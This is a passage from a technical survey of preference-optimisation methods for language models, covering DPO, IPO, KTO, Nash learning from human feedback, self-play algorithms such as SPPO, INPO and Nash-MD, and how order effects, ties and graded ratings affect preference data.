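Any asymmetric targets for the winner and the loser are equal and opposite targets plus the same constant for every response in the data. If the winner gets +w and the loser gets −v, the targets are +(w + v)/2 and −(w + v)/2 with (w − v)/2 added to both. For example, targets of +1 and −0.5 are +0.75 and −0.75 with 0.25 added to each.

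If the responses come from the policy that is training, the constant has no effect on average. The expected update is the average of the target times ∇log π(y), the direction that makes y more probable. A constant target k contributes

Σ π(y) k ∇log π(y) = k ∇ Σ π(y) = k ∇1 = 0.

In reinforcement learning, a constant subtracted from every reward is called a baseline. Rewards of 1 for winning and 0 for losing give the same expected update as +1/2 and −1/2, and centring them only reduces noise. Wu and colleagues use this argument to justify replacing the exact normalising term with 1/2. On the policy's own samples, equal and opposite targets (meaning 3) are therefore a convention that needs no justification from Bradley-Terry or anything else.

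The cancellation fails on older data, where the responses come from a different policy μ. The constant then contributes Σ μ(y) k ∇log π(y), which is generally not zero. This is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the dataset's responses, multiplied by k. It pushes the policy toward every response in the dataset, including the losers, when winners get the larger weight (k > 0), and away from every response, including the winners, when losers do (k < 0). Multiplying each update by π(y)/μ(y) can restore the cancellation. GRPO does this, except that it limits large ratios by clipping.

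SPPO is an intermediate case because it samples responses at the start of a round and then trains on them for many steps. The error in log Z_t cancels at the first step, but stops cancelling as the policy moves away from π_t. Because SPPO's targets are too high, the error then acts as a positive constant, which partly trains the policy to imitate all the sampled responses.

Equal and opposite targets also rely on having one loser for every winner, which pairs guarantee. When Guo and colleagues extend their method, PRO, to single responses marked good or bad, they subtract the dataset's average mark from each mark. With one good response for every hundred bad ones, and marks of +1/2 and −1/2, the centred targets are +0.99 for a good response and −0.01 for a bad one. These targets differ greatly in size but add up to zero over the dataset. Guo and colleagues report that PRO performed about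 as well with this 1:100 ratio as with balanced data.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measured what raising winners and lowering losers each contribute. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, once with DPO on fixed pairs and once with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples from the current policy. Every 1,000 steps, they checked whether each half of the gradient moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. In DPO, both halves shaped the final responses, though lowering losers had little influence at first and dominated later. In PPO, only raising good responses shaped the final responses, while lowering bad ones mainly supported exploration. DPO and PPO differ in more than the age of their data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, but it suggests that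 equal pushes on the winner and the loser can have quite different effects. Wang and colleagues also found that adjusting the strength of individual components carefully can improve performance, which suggests that equal weights aren't always best.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The most common complaint about equal and opposite updates is that DPO often makes the preferred response less probable. One reason is that, as Kim and colleagues showed, DPO's loss does not change when the probabilities of both responses shrink by the same factor. The same is true of IPO's loss, which also depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios.

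Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the fall in the winner's log-probability to the shared network, which can move both log-probabilities the same way, just as it can move two reward scores. Let g⁺ and g⁻ now be the gradients of log π(y⁺) and log π(y⁻), and suppose |g⁺| = 1, |g⁻| = 2 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.6. By the earlier formulas for reward scores, a small DPO step changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the loser's in proportion to 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both responses become less probable, but the gap between them grows in proportion to 1.8, which lowers the loss. If the winner has the longer gradient instead, both can become more probable, which is a safety concern when the rejected response is harmful.

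The two gradients overlap most when the responses share most of their words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short texts. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more probable. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed and in nearly the same direction at many of the shared words. The theory does not fully explain this result. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the runs with shared endings did not meet their condition for the winner's probability to fall, and they suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose.

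Unequal weights are a more natural choice if the aim is to move the two probabilities in opposite directions. With a weight of w on the winner and v on the loser, the winner's change becomes w|g⁺|² − v g⁺·g⁻ and the loser's becomes w g⁺·g⁻ − v|g⁻|². In the example above, the winner rises and the loser falls for any ratio w/v between 1.6 and 2.5. Yuan and colleagues propose setting w/v to |g⁻|/|g⁺|, which is 2 here. To a first approximation, this choice never lowers the winner's probability or raises the loser's, because g⁺·g⁻ cannot exceed |g⁺||g⁻|.

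They also compared nine losses on a dataset of summaries. With Mistral 7B, the probabilities of both the winner and the loser fell under DPO, and their length-averaged probabilities fell under IPO. Losses that add a reward for the winner's probability raised it. SPPO raised the winner's probability and lowered the loser's, which is consistent with its separate targets. Those targets give the winner the stronger push whenever the two log-ratios sum to less than zero, as they do when both probabilities have fallen. The imitation effect of setting SPPO's targets too high may also have helped.

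Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at the optimum instead of the individual steps. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset. Under that objective, a response in the dataset ends up with at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability unless its reward exceeds that of every response outside the dataset. This can apply to both the winner and the loser. The DPO loss doesn't distinguish this objective from the standard one, whose optimum has no such property, so the result doesn't prove that DPO training ends at this optimum. Asadi and colleagues add constraints that limit how much probability moves away from the compared pair, and argue that IPO has the same weakness.

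The gradients overlap because of the words in the responses and the weights of the network, and a common shift leaves the loss unchanged because the loss depends on a difference. Neither cause involves the raters' preference probabilities, so both problems would remain even if every rater followed Bradley-Terry exactly. A more general preference model would not remove them either, as IPO shows.

PRO's remedy also doesn't depend on the preference model. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss and observe that its regulariser doesn't need labels, so it can cover every possible response instead of only the compared ones. To make this computationally feasible, PRO treats all the unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. At the optimum of the idealised loss, if one exists, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is higher for preferred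 responses than for unseen ones, and lower for rejected responses than for unseen ones, so the winner and the loser can't both fall relative to the unseen responses.

### KTO as a deliberate asymmetry

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) deliberately gives up the equal and opposite pattern to reflect people's aversion to losses. Wu and colleagues trace its loss function to Kahneman and Tversky's account of human utility, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO also has a practical motivation, since it only needs each response to be marked as good or bad, which Guo and colleagues point out takes less effort than comparing two responses.

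Let a now be the implicit reward of a good response and b that of a bad one. If we add the two weights that Yuan and colleagues list to the simplified loss that Wu and colleagues give, the loss is

λ⁺ σ(c − a) + λ⁻ σ(b − c),

where c is the reference point, β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. Training raises a above c and lowers b below c. The two responses never enter the same comparison, although they share c.

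The asymmetry comes from the weights, which developers can set to different values, and from the shape of σ. Because σ is steepest at the reference point c, a response receives less force the further its implicit reward is from c. With equal weights and c = 0, a good response at a = 2 receives a force of 0.10 and a bad one at b = 0 receives 0.25, whereas DPO would apply the same force to both.

KTO usually trains on a fixed dataset, so the difference between its weights changes the average update, unlike a true baseline. At the start of training, when a, b and c are all zero, weights of 1 and 1.5 give forces of +0.25 and −0.375. These equal ±0.3125 plus a constant of −0.0625, and the constant pushes down every response in a balanced dataset. A weighting that copies people's aversion to losses could therefore make good responses less probable when they resemble bad ones. Yuan and colleagues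 conclude that they cannot make a general prediction about KTO from their theory, because developers tune the two weights to each task and dataset.

KTO doesn't need Bradley-Terry or complementarity, because good and bad marks are not comparisons. But the marks do depend on comparisons when developers build them from pairs by calling each winner good and each loser bad. KTO then treats relative judgments as absolute ones. If A beats B and B beats C, B is marked bad in the first pair and good in the second. A poor answer is also marked good if it beats a worse one.

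## Two-player formulations and the use of one policy for both players

SPPO's ideal update is a standard way to solve a two-player game. Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al.) trains a policy to solve that game, with each player's chance of winning as its payoff. Using one policy for both players (meaning 4) requires complementarity but not the Bradley-Terry model.

### Why one policy is enough

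P(π ≻ π') denotes the average of P(y ≻ y') when y is drawn from π and y' from π'. Since P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 for every pair of responses, P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) = 1 as well. The game with these probabilities as payoffs is therefore constant-sum, and a policy wins half the time against a copy of itself.

An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. If there are finitely many responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium. Let (π, π') be any equilibrium.

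1. The second player could copy π, which would hold the first player to 1/2. Since π' is at least as good for the second player, the first player's payoff is at most 1/2.
2. The first player could copy π' and get 1/2, so its payoff is also at least 1/2. The value of the game is therefore exactly 1/2.
3. No switch by the second player pushes the first player below 1/2, so P(π ≻ ρ) ≥ 1/2 for every policy ρ. This makes π a Nash policy.
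4. By complementarity, P(ρ ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 for every ρ. If both players use π, each gets 1/2 and neither can do better, so (π, π) is an equilibrium too.

The proof doesn't use scores, a link function or transitivity. It shows that there is an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, but there may be others. For example, if raters are evenly split on every pair, any two policies form an equilibrium.

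### What the KL penalty adds

With a penalty for drift from the reference policy, the first player's payoff becomes

J(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref),

and the second player gets 1 − J. The last term has no effect on the first player's choice, but it keeps the game constant-sum. Because both players have the same reference policy and the same τ, J(π, π') + J(π', π) = 1, and the proof above works with J in place of P.

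Munos and colleagues prove that the penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose there were two different Nash policies, π and ρ, each guaranteeing a payoff of at least 1/2, and let m be their half-and-half mixture. Because the KL divergence is strictly convex, the penalty for m is smaller than the average of the penalties for π and ρ. So m would have a payoff above 1/2 against every opponent, including itself, which is impossible because J(m, m) is exactly 1/2.

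The unique equilibrium policy satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself.

One policy can't serve for both players if their penalties differ. In the Paris example, a penalty of 0.1 led to odds of about 20 to 1 for the fuller answer. A player with a penalty of 0.3 would favour it at only 2.7 to 1, whatever the opponent does. The players' policies would also differ if they had different reference policies.

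### The Nash policy of a cycle

In the running example, raters prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with 0.7 and C to A with 0.6. Any policy that gives a single response loses to another one, so without a penalty the Nash policy has to mix. Suppose it makes all three responses do equally well against it. Then A's gains against B must cancel its losses to C, so 0.3π(B) = 0.1π(C), and C must be three times as probable as B. The same condition for C gives 0.1π(A) = 0.2π(B), so A must be twice as probable as B. The Nash policy is therefore

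π(A) = 1/3, π(B) = 1/6, π(C) = 1/2.

Each response wins half the time against this policy. For A, the win probability is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

The scalar score fit to evenly spread comparisons ranked A first. Maximising that score without a penalty gives a policy that always answers A, and a policy that always answers C beats it 60% of the time. No policy can win more than half its comparisons with the Nash policy. In this example, though, the Nash policy doesn't win more than half its comparisons with any other policy either, and it wins exactly half against the policy that always answers A.

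C leads only when the penalty is weak. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A about 44% of the time, C 37% and B 20%. At τ = 0.01, it gives A 35% of the time, C 49% and B 16%, which is close to the unpenalised solution. RLHF with the scalar fit and a penalty of 0.1 gives A 97% of the time.

Social choice theorists call a distribution of this kind a maximal lottery: no other lottery over the candidates beats it on average. It has a property that matters for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose C comes in three equivalent wordings. The Nash policy can split C's half among them and leave A and B as they were. Under uniform sampling over the five responses, however, the average win rates become 0.50 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.48 for each wording of C, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would now put B first. (With a KL penalty, the wordings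 matter to the Nash policy too, through their probabilities under the reference policy.)

### Training a policy against itself

The simplest form of self-play replaces the policy in each round with the best response to it. In the example, the policy never settles, because C is the best response to A, B to C, and A to B. Practical algorithms take smaller steps.

The usual guarantee for self-play comes from online learning theory. Suppose a policy trains for T rounds and faces its own current version in each. It wins half the time in every round, for a total of T/2. Its regret R is the amount by which the best fixed policy would have exceeded that total against the same opponents. Any policy ρ therefore wins at most T/2 + R over the T rounds, so its win rate against the average of the policies π₁ to π_T is at most 1/2 + R/T. Standard algorithms keep R to the order of √T, so any opponent's advantage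 over the average policy shrinks like 1/√T. The total of T/2 depends on complementarity, without which a policy's record against itself would not indicate how it does against others.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this guarantee with the KL penalty included. An average of many policies is awkward for language models, however, since developers would have to store all of them. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, and INPO, the algorithm in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, have guarantees for the last policy alone. With a step size η, both use the update

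π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−ητ} π_ref(y)^{ητ} exp(η P(y ≻ opponent)).

INPO and Nash-MD differ only in the opponent. INPO uses the current policy π_t, while Nash-MD uses a geometric mixture of π_t and the reference policy, with the same exponents as in the update. The two players in Nash-MD are therefore not quite the same policy until training ends.

For a suitable schedule of step sizes, Munos and colleagues prove that

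KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

INPO's bound has the same form, with 32C² in place of 8. Here C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, and the log-ratios between the policies and the reference policy are assumed never to exceed B. Nash-MD's bound doesn't need this assumption. Both results assume exact updates. Even then, with τ = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates. Developers run far fewer rounds, with approximate updates, so the theorems are better evidence that the method has the right target than that training reaches it.

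INPO avoids estimating win rates by using the same technique as IPO. It samples both responses from π_t, collects a preference label for the pair, and minimizes a squared loss with a target gap of η/2. The gap compares the new policy with the mixture of π_t and π_ref in the update above. The technique requires independent samples from the opponent, which are harder to obtain in Nash-MD because its opponent is a mixture.

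Munos and colleagues compared several opponents on a summarisation task, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. A policy trained against an opponent that put a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy beat pure self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Pure self-play won 49% of comparisons with RLHF, and training against the fixed reference policy won only 15%. They don't claim that this settles which approach is better, because the RLHF policy relied on a separate reward model of unknown relative quality and they did not tune each method. The results suggest that an opponent slightly different from the policy itself can work better than an exact copy, although the goal in both cases is the symmetric equilibrium.

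INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a model based on LLaMA-3-8B, a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over the online RLHF methods that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. We can't tell from this result whether cycles in the preferences contributed to the gain.

### When the Nash policy mixes responses

Without a penalty, and if no two responses are exactly tied, the Nash policy gives a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Because the game is symmetric, no response can beat a Nash policy more than half the time. A policy that always gives y can therefore be a Nash policy only if no response beats y. Conversely, if y beats every other response, any policy that sometimes gives another response loses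 to y more than half the time. A Nash policy that mixes responses must use at least three, because in a mixture of two, the one that beats the other would beat the mixture more than half the time.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how often this happens. In their model, m raters each rank n responses, and majority vote decides every pair. The rankings come from a Luce model, in which positive weights make some rankings more likely than others; with equal weights, all rankings are equally likely. They prove two results for three or more raters:

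- The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − e^(−poly(n)), where poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. It approaches one very quickly as responses are added.
- If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors. That is 1/√n for three raters and 1/n for any even number.

Cycles are much less common in small cases. With three raters, three responses and equal weights, only 12 of the 216 possible sets of rankings, or about 6%, produce a cycle.

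The first result is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it appears. With equal weights, the population is evenly split on every pair, and a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores fits that exactly. The cycles come from taking majority votes in a small panel while the number of responses, n, grows. Bounded weights also rule out a large gap in quality between good responses and useless ones. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, but most of them would lose to any sensible answer, so n is a poor measure of how many responses are competitive. The theorems show that small panels easily produce cyclic majorities, not that people's preferences are cyclic.

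### Which payoffs keep these properties

The payoff can also be a function Ψ of the preference probability. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a game in which the first player receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) and the second player tries to minimize it. They work out which choices of Ψ preserve three properties of the first player's equilibrium policy.

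One of these involves the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the running example, it contains A, B and C. A method is Smith consistent if its policy only gives responses in the set.

| Property, for all preferences without ties | Necessary and sufficient condition on Ψ |
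|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency: always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Condorcet consistency, and mixes responses if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |

The last two rows assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

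Only Smith consistency therefore requires an antisymmetry condition. The equation in the last row means that Ψ(t) − Ψ(1/2) changes sign when t becomes 1 − t, so subtracting the constant Ψ(1/2) from the payoff makes the game symmetric between the players. Condorcet consistency does not even require the payoff to increase with t, as long as it separates wins from losses.

The function t², which squares the preference probability, meets the first two conditions but not the third. Take two cycles of three responses each, where each response beats the next in its own cycle with probability 0.9, and every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one with probability 0.55. The Smith set is the upper cycle. If both players choose at random within the same cycle, the first player's average payoff is (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 0.357. If it uses the upper cycle against the lower,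 it gets 0.55² = 0.303, even though it wins more often. The first player therefore does better in the same cycle as its opponent, and the second does better in the other cycle. At equilibrium the first player uses the lower cycle 26% of the time and the second uses it 74% of the time, so without antisymmetry the game loses both Smith consistency and the shared policy.

The log-odds payoff, log(t/(1−t)), satisfies the condition for Smith consistency. Under Bradley-Terry, it equals r(y) − r(y'), and the game reduces to RLHF. Shi and colleagues therefore see the game with this payoff as a natural extension of RLHF to preferences that don't follow Bradley-Terry. In the running example, the log-odds payoff gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.32, 0.15 and 0.53, close to those of the original Nash policy. A payoff of +1 for beating a response by majority and −1 for losing to it gives A, B and C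 each a probability of 1/3. So the choice of payoff affects the probabilities within the Smith set, but every Smith-consistent payoff keeps the policy inside that set.

That +1/−1 payoff is discontinuous at 1/2, so the table's third condition doesn't apply to it. Shi and colleagues show that such a step function is Smith consistent even if wins and losses have payoffs of different sizes, such as +2 and −1. Smith consistency therefore requires antisymmetry for payoffs that are continuous at 1/2, but not for all payoffs.

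The result also applies to learned preference models, because a model that distorts the true probabilities acts somewhat like Ψ. Condorcet consistency still holds if the model matches the majority preference on every pair and gives identical responses a probability of 1/2. Smith consistency also requires complementarity, which Shi and colleagues point out is not guaranteed by several models in use, including those of Munos and colleagues and of SPPO.

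### Games that need two policies

Two policies can have the same average win rate even if one of them loses badly to certain responses. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, therefore replace the average with a convex risk measure. One example is a response's average win probability against the tenth of opposing responses it is least likely to beat.

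The equilibrium stays symmetric if the preferences are complementary and both players apply the same risk measure to their own winnings. Complementary preferences mean that each player's chance of winning is one minus the opponent's. Adding a constant to every outcome also adds the same constant to these risk measures. The two players' risk-adjusted payoffs therefore differ by the same constant for every response, and this constant cancels when the policy's probabilities are normalized. The proof assumes that there is only one equilibrium, which Horwitz and colleagues prove separately for cases where the risk adjustment is mild compared with the KL penalty.

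Without complementarity, the two payoffs generally differ by more than a constant, and the players' equilibrium policies then differ. This can happen even with ordinary averages. For example, the earlier order-sensitive preference model gives y a 0.8 chance of being preferred when y comes first, and y' a 0.3 chance when y' comes first. Suppose the first player's response always comes first and identical responses get 0.5. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the first player chooses y 89% of the time and the second chooses it 95% of the time. Not every violation has this effect. If coming first added 0.05 to a response's chance in every comparison, including those between identical responses, the payoffs would shift by a constant and both players could still use the same policy.

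The symmetry also breaks when the two players have different attitudes to risk. Horwitz and colleagues suggest pairing an optimistic player with a pessimistic one, which requires training two policies and holding both in memory. Their paper also contains a Stackelberg (leader-follower) game, in which the follower is a running estimate of the bias that small samples introduce into the policy's gradient. This game has only one policy, which still plays against itself.

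A leader-follower game between two policies is deliberately asymmetric. Suppose the follower sees the leader's response before choosing its own. In the running example, it answers A with C, B with A, and C with B, so the leader wins 40%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. The leader therefore always gives A. Complementarity still holds, but the leader now needs a response that is hard to improve on, while the follower needs to improve on whatever response it sees. The follower's advantage depends on seeing the response itself. If it knew only the leader's policy, the leader could use the Nash policy and still win half the time.

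### Objections to Nash policies

A Nash policy can ignore a large minority. If y and y' are the only possible responses and 51% of raters prefer y, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives y. Some researchers would prefer the policy to reflect how the population divides. Under Bradley-Terry, preference matching is a target under which the policy gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 51 to 49 split among raters becomes the same split in the policy's answers.

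Liu and colleagues reply that the Nash policy preserves minority preferences when there is no Condorcet winner, because it then has to mix. But the probabilities in the mixture depend on the majority margins in the cycle and need not match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle, with margins above one half of 0.15 for A over B, 0.25 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. The Nash policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. B is the favourite of 35% of people but appears less often than C, the favourite of 25%. Under Bradley-Terry, where there are no cycles, an unpenalised Nash policy can mix only if responses tie for first place.

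Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff doesn't solve this. Suppose the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, the payoff for identical responses is a constant, and neither depends on the number of responses, n. Then no choice of function and constant makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every target. A solution exists if the payoff may depend on n, but n is unknown and enormous for a language model.

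That theorem covers games without a KL penalty. With the penalty, a log-odds payoff under Bradley-Terry, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1 give an equilibrium proportional to exp(r(y)), which is exactly the preference-matching target. So the impossibility is partly a result of leaving the penalty out. However, actual reference policies are far from uniform over all possible texts, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to define the target when preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry.

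Munos and colleagues offer a different defence: Nash policies respond smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle. A small change in the size of one group changes the Nash policy slightly, but it makes the reward-maximising policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another. This advantage holds inside a cycle but disappears when a majority preference reverses. With two responses, moving from 49% to 51% support flips the unpenalised Nash policy completely, just as it flips the RLHF policy.

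Nash policies also have the weakness shown in the Pell Grant example, since win rates don't measure how much people care. The best defence is the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues, which limits the loss in average benefit.

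## Order effects, ties, graded ratings and label noise

General preference models and symmetric games drop the shared score but keep complementarity, the assumption that two responses' chances of winning add up to one. Raw preference data often violate this assumption. A rater's choice may depend on which response comes first, some raters declare a tie, and some datasets record a grade instead of a winner. Developers can nearly always process such data to satisfy the assumption, but their method affects what the resulting probabilities mean.

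### Averaging over the two orders

Suppose y wins 70% of comparisons when raters see it first, and y' wins 45% when they see y' first. Without an order effect, these two rates would add up to 1, but here the total is 1.15. When shown second, y wins 55% and y' wins 30%. If each order is equally common, y wins (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625 of the time and y' wins (0.45 + 0.30)/2 = 0.375.

As with a preference model that runs in both orders, the averages add up to one whatever the raters do. Let Q(y, y') be the chance that y wins when y comes first. The average for y is

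P(y ≻ y') = ½ [Q(y, y') + 1 − Q(y', y)].

Swapping the responses exchanges the two Q terms, so they cancel when we add the averages for y and y'. The averages would sum to 1 even if we replaced Q with random numbers. They also sum to 1 for a rater who always picks the first response without reading, since each response then averages 0.5. Complementarity after averaging is therefore no evidence that raters judged quality.

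The size of the preference is also uncertain. At least three explanations fit the 70% and 45%:

- Coming first adds 0.075 to a response's chance of winning, and the underlying preference for y is 0.625.
- Coming first adds 0.32 to a response's log-odds, and the underlying preference is 0.628.
- 15% of raters always pick the first response, and the rest prefer y with probability 0.647.

The average recovers the underlying preference only in the first case, although the errors here are small. They can be larger if the benefit of coming first differs between the two responses. Suppose y wins 80% of the time when it comes first, and y' wins 60% of the time when y' comes first. The average favours y by 60 to 40. But the same results could also arise if raters had no preference and coming first added 0.30 to y's probability of winning and only 0.10 to that of y'. Averaging removes only the part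 of the order effect that the two responses share. In the earlier example, y wins 55% of the time even from second place, so raters do prefer it unless coming first can hurt a response. Averaging also does not remove biases unrelated to order, such as a liking for long answers.

Averaging Bradley-Terry preferences over both orders can also give probabilities that don't fit the model. If coming first always adds b to the log-odds and the score gap is d, the averaged probability is ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]. This depends only on d and is symmetric, so meaning 2 still holds, but the link is no longer logistic.

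All of this requires the two orders to be equally common. If raters see y first 90% of the time, its overall win rate is 0.685 instead of 0.625. If nobody corrects for order, the two players of a preference game may need different policies.

### Two ways to remove ties

Suppose y wins 50% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 20%. Giving each response half credit for a tie gives y a score of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Discarding ties gives it 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With either method, the two responses' scores sum to 1, and the same response always leads. Discarding ties makes the lead larger because it divides the lead by the share of comparisons that were not ties.

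With 20% ties, the difference between counting each tie as half a win and discarding ties is minor. If y wins 8%, loses 2% and ties 90%, half credit gives 0.53 and discarding gives 0.80. Half credit matches the result of a forced choice in which undecided raters flip a coin. Discarding ties measures preference only among raters who have one.

The choice matters more when some pairs tie more often than others. In the running example, half credit gives 0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. Suppose only the last pair has ties, with C winning 30% of comparisons, losing 10% and tying 60%. Discarding ties raises C's win rate over A to 0.75. The Nash policy without a penalty then outputs B 33% of the time instead of 17%, even though the raters' judgments are the same.

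### Models with a probability for ties

Two extensions of Bradley-Terry treat a tie as a third outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each. Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that a judge may not notice small differences. In their model the judge perceives the score gap d plus logistic noise, and declares a tie if the result lies between −α and α. This gives

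P(y wins) = σ(d − α) and P(y' wins) = σ(−d − α),

and the rest is the probability of a tie.

Davidson, in 1970, wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio of wins to losses is exp(d). He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With a constant ν that controls how common ties are, his model gives

P(y wins) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2ν e^(−d/2)).

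For the split of 50, 30 and 20, the Rao-Kupper model gives a score gap of 0.42 and Davidson's model gives 0.51. Davidson's gap equals the Bradley-Terry gap after discarding ties, because discarding them does not change the ratio of wins to losses. So if ties follow Davidson's model, discarding them loses data but does not distort the scores. If ties follow the Rao-Kupper model, the resulting probabilities do not fit Bradley-Terry, whether ties are discarded or given half credit. Half credit gives ½ [σ(d + α) + σ(d − α)], the same formula as averaging over order, with the tie threshold in place of the bonus for coming first.

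Both models replace complementarity with a three-way version. Swapping the responses exchanges the win and loss probabilities and leaves the tie probability unchanged, and the three probabilities sum to one. Both models also keep a shared score, so neither can represent a cycle.

Chen and colleagues put these models into DPO, as DPO-RK and DPO-D, by using the difference in implicit rewards as d. They set the constants so that two equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a win widens the gap between the two implicit rewards, as in ordinary DPO. Training on a tie narrows the gap, and has no effect when the rewards are equal. At a gap of 2, the gradient of the tie loss with respect to each implicit reward has magnitude 0.67 in DPO-RK and 0.23 in DPO-D, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary DPO loss with half credit. In all three cases, the gradients for the two responses are equal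 and opposite.

The experiments covered translation and summarisation. For each sentence to translate, a model produced 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the results worse. DPO-RK and DPO-D used the same tied pairs and performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference policy.

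The benefit was clearest on new pairs. With β = 0.1, Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper rule to classify unseen pairs as clear or tied. The DPO model trained only on clear pairs classified 60% of all pairs and 33% of tied pairs correctly, compared with 73% and 72% for DPO-RK. On tied pairs, the standard deviation of the reward gaps was 13.2 for the DPO model and 1.3 for DPO-RK. A model trained only on clear pairs therefore tends to assign large reward gaps to pairs that are nearly equal. But these ties came from automatic scores rather than human judgments, and ordinary DPO had to treat each one as a win. The comparison also doesn't test whether a tie model does better than simple half credit.

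### Graded ratings

Some annotators choose among grades, for instance from −3 ("y is significantly worse than y'") through 0 ("about equal") to +3 ("y is significantly better"). *Beyond Binary Preferences* treats these as ordinal data, meaning that the grades have an order but no fixed distances between them. A reward model scores both responses, and learned thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven intervals. If s is the gap r(y) − r(y') and k is a positive grade,

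P(grade at least k) = σ(s − ζ_k) and P(grade at most −k) = σ(ζ_{−k} − s).

With only three grades and thresholds at −α and α, the ordinal model is exactly the Rao-Kupper model. More grades add thresholds further out. The model learns these distances from the data, whereas earlier methods set them by hand. For example, "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tests requiring score margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four strengths of preference.

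The thresholds are symmetric if ζ_{−k} = −ζ_k for every k. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that they must be symmetric if grade k at a gap of s is always as likely as grade −k at a gap of −s. The proof starts with the top grade, which has probability σ(s − ζ_3) at gap s, and the bottom grade, which has probability σ(ζ_{−3} + s) at gap −s. These are equal for every s only if ζ_{−3} = −ζ_3. The same argument applies to the next pair of thresholds, and so on inwards. The proof works for any strictly increasing symmetric link, so the theorem depends on a shared score but not on the logistic function.

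The paper also offers a version with independent thresholds, citing loss aversion and negativity bias to argue that people may hesitate more to endorse a response strongly than to criticise one strongly. But the grades don't distinguish endorsement from criticism. "y is significantly better than y'" and "y' is significantly worse than y" are the same judgment, and whether it counts as +3 or −3 depends only on the order in which the dataset lists the responses. Reluctance to use extreme grades would push both outer thresholds outwards, which symmetric thresholds allow.

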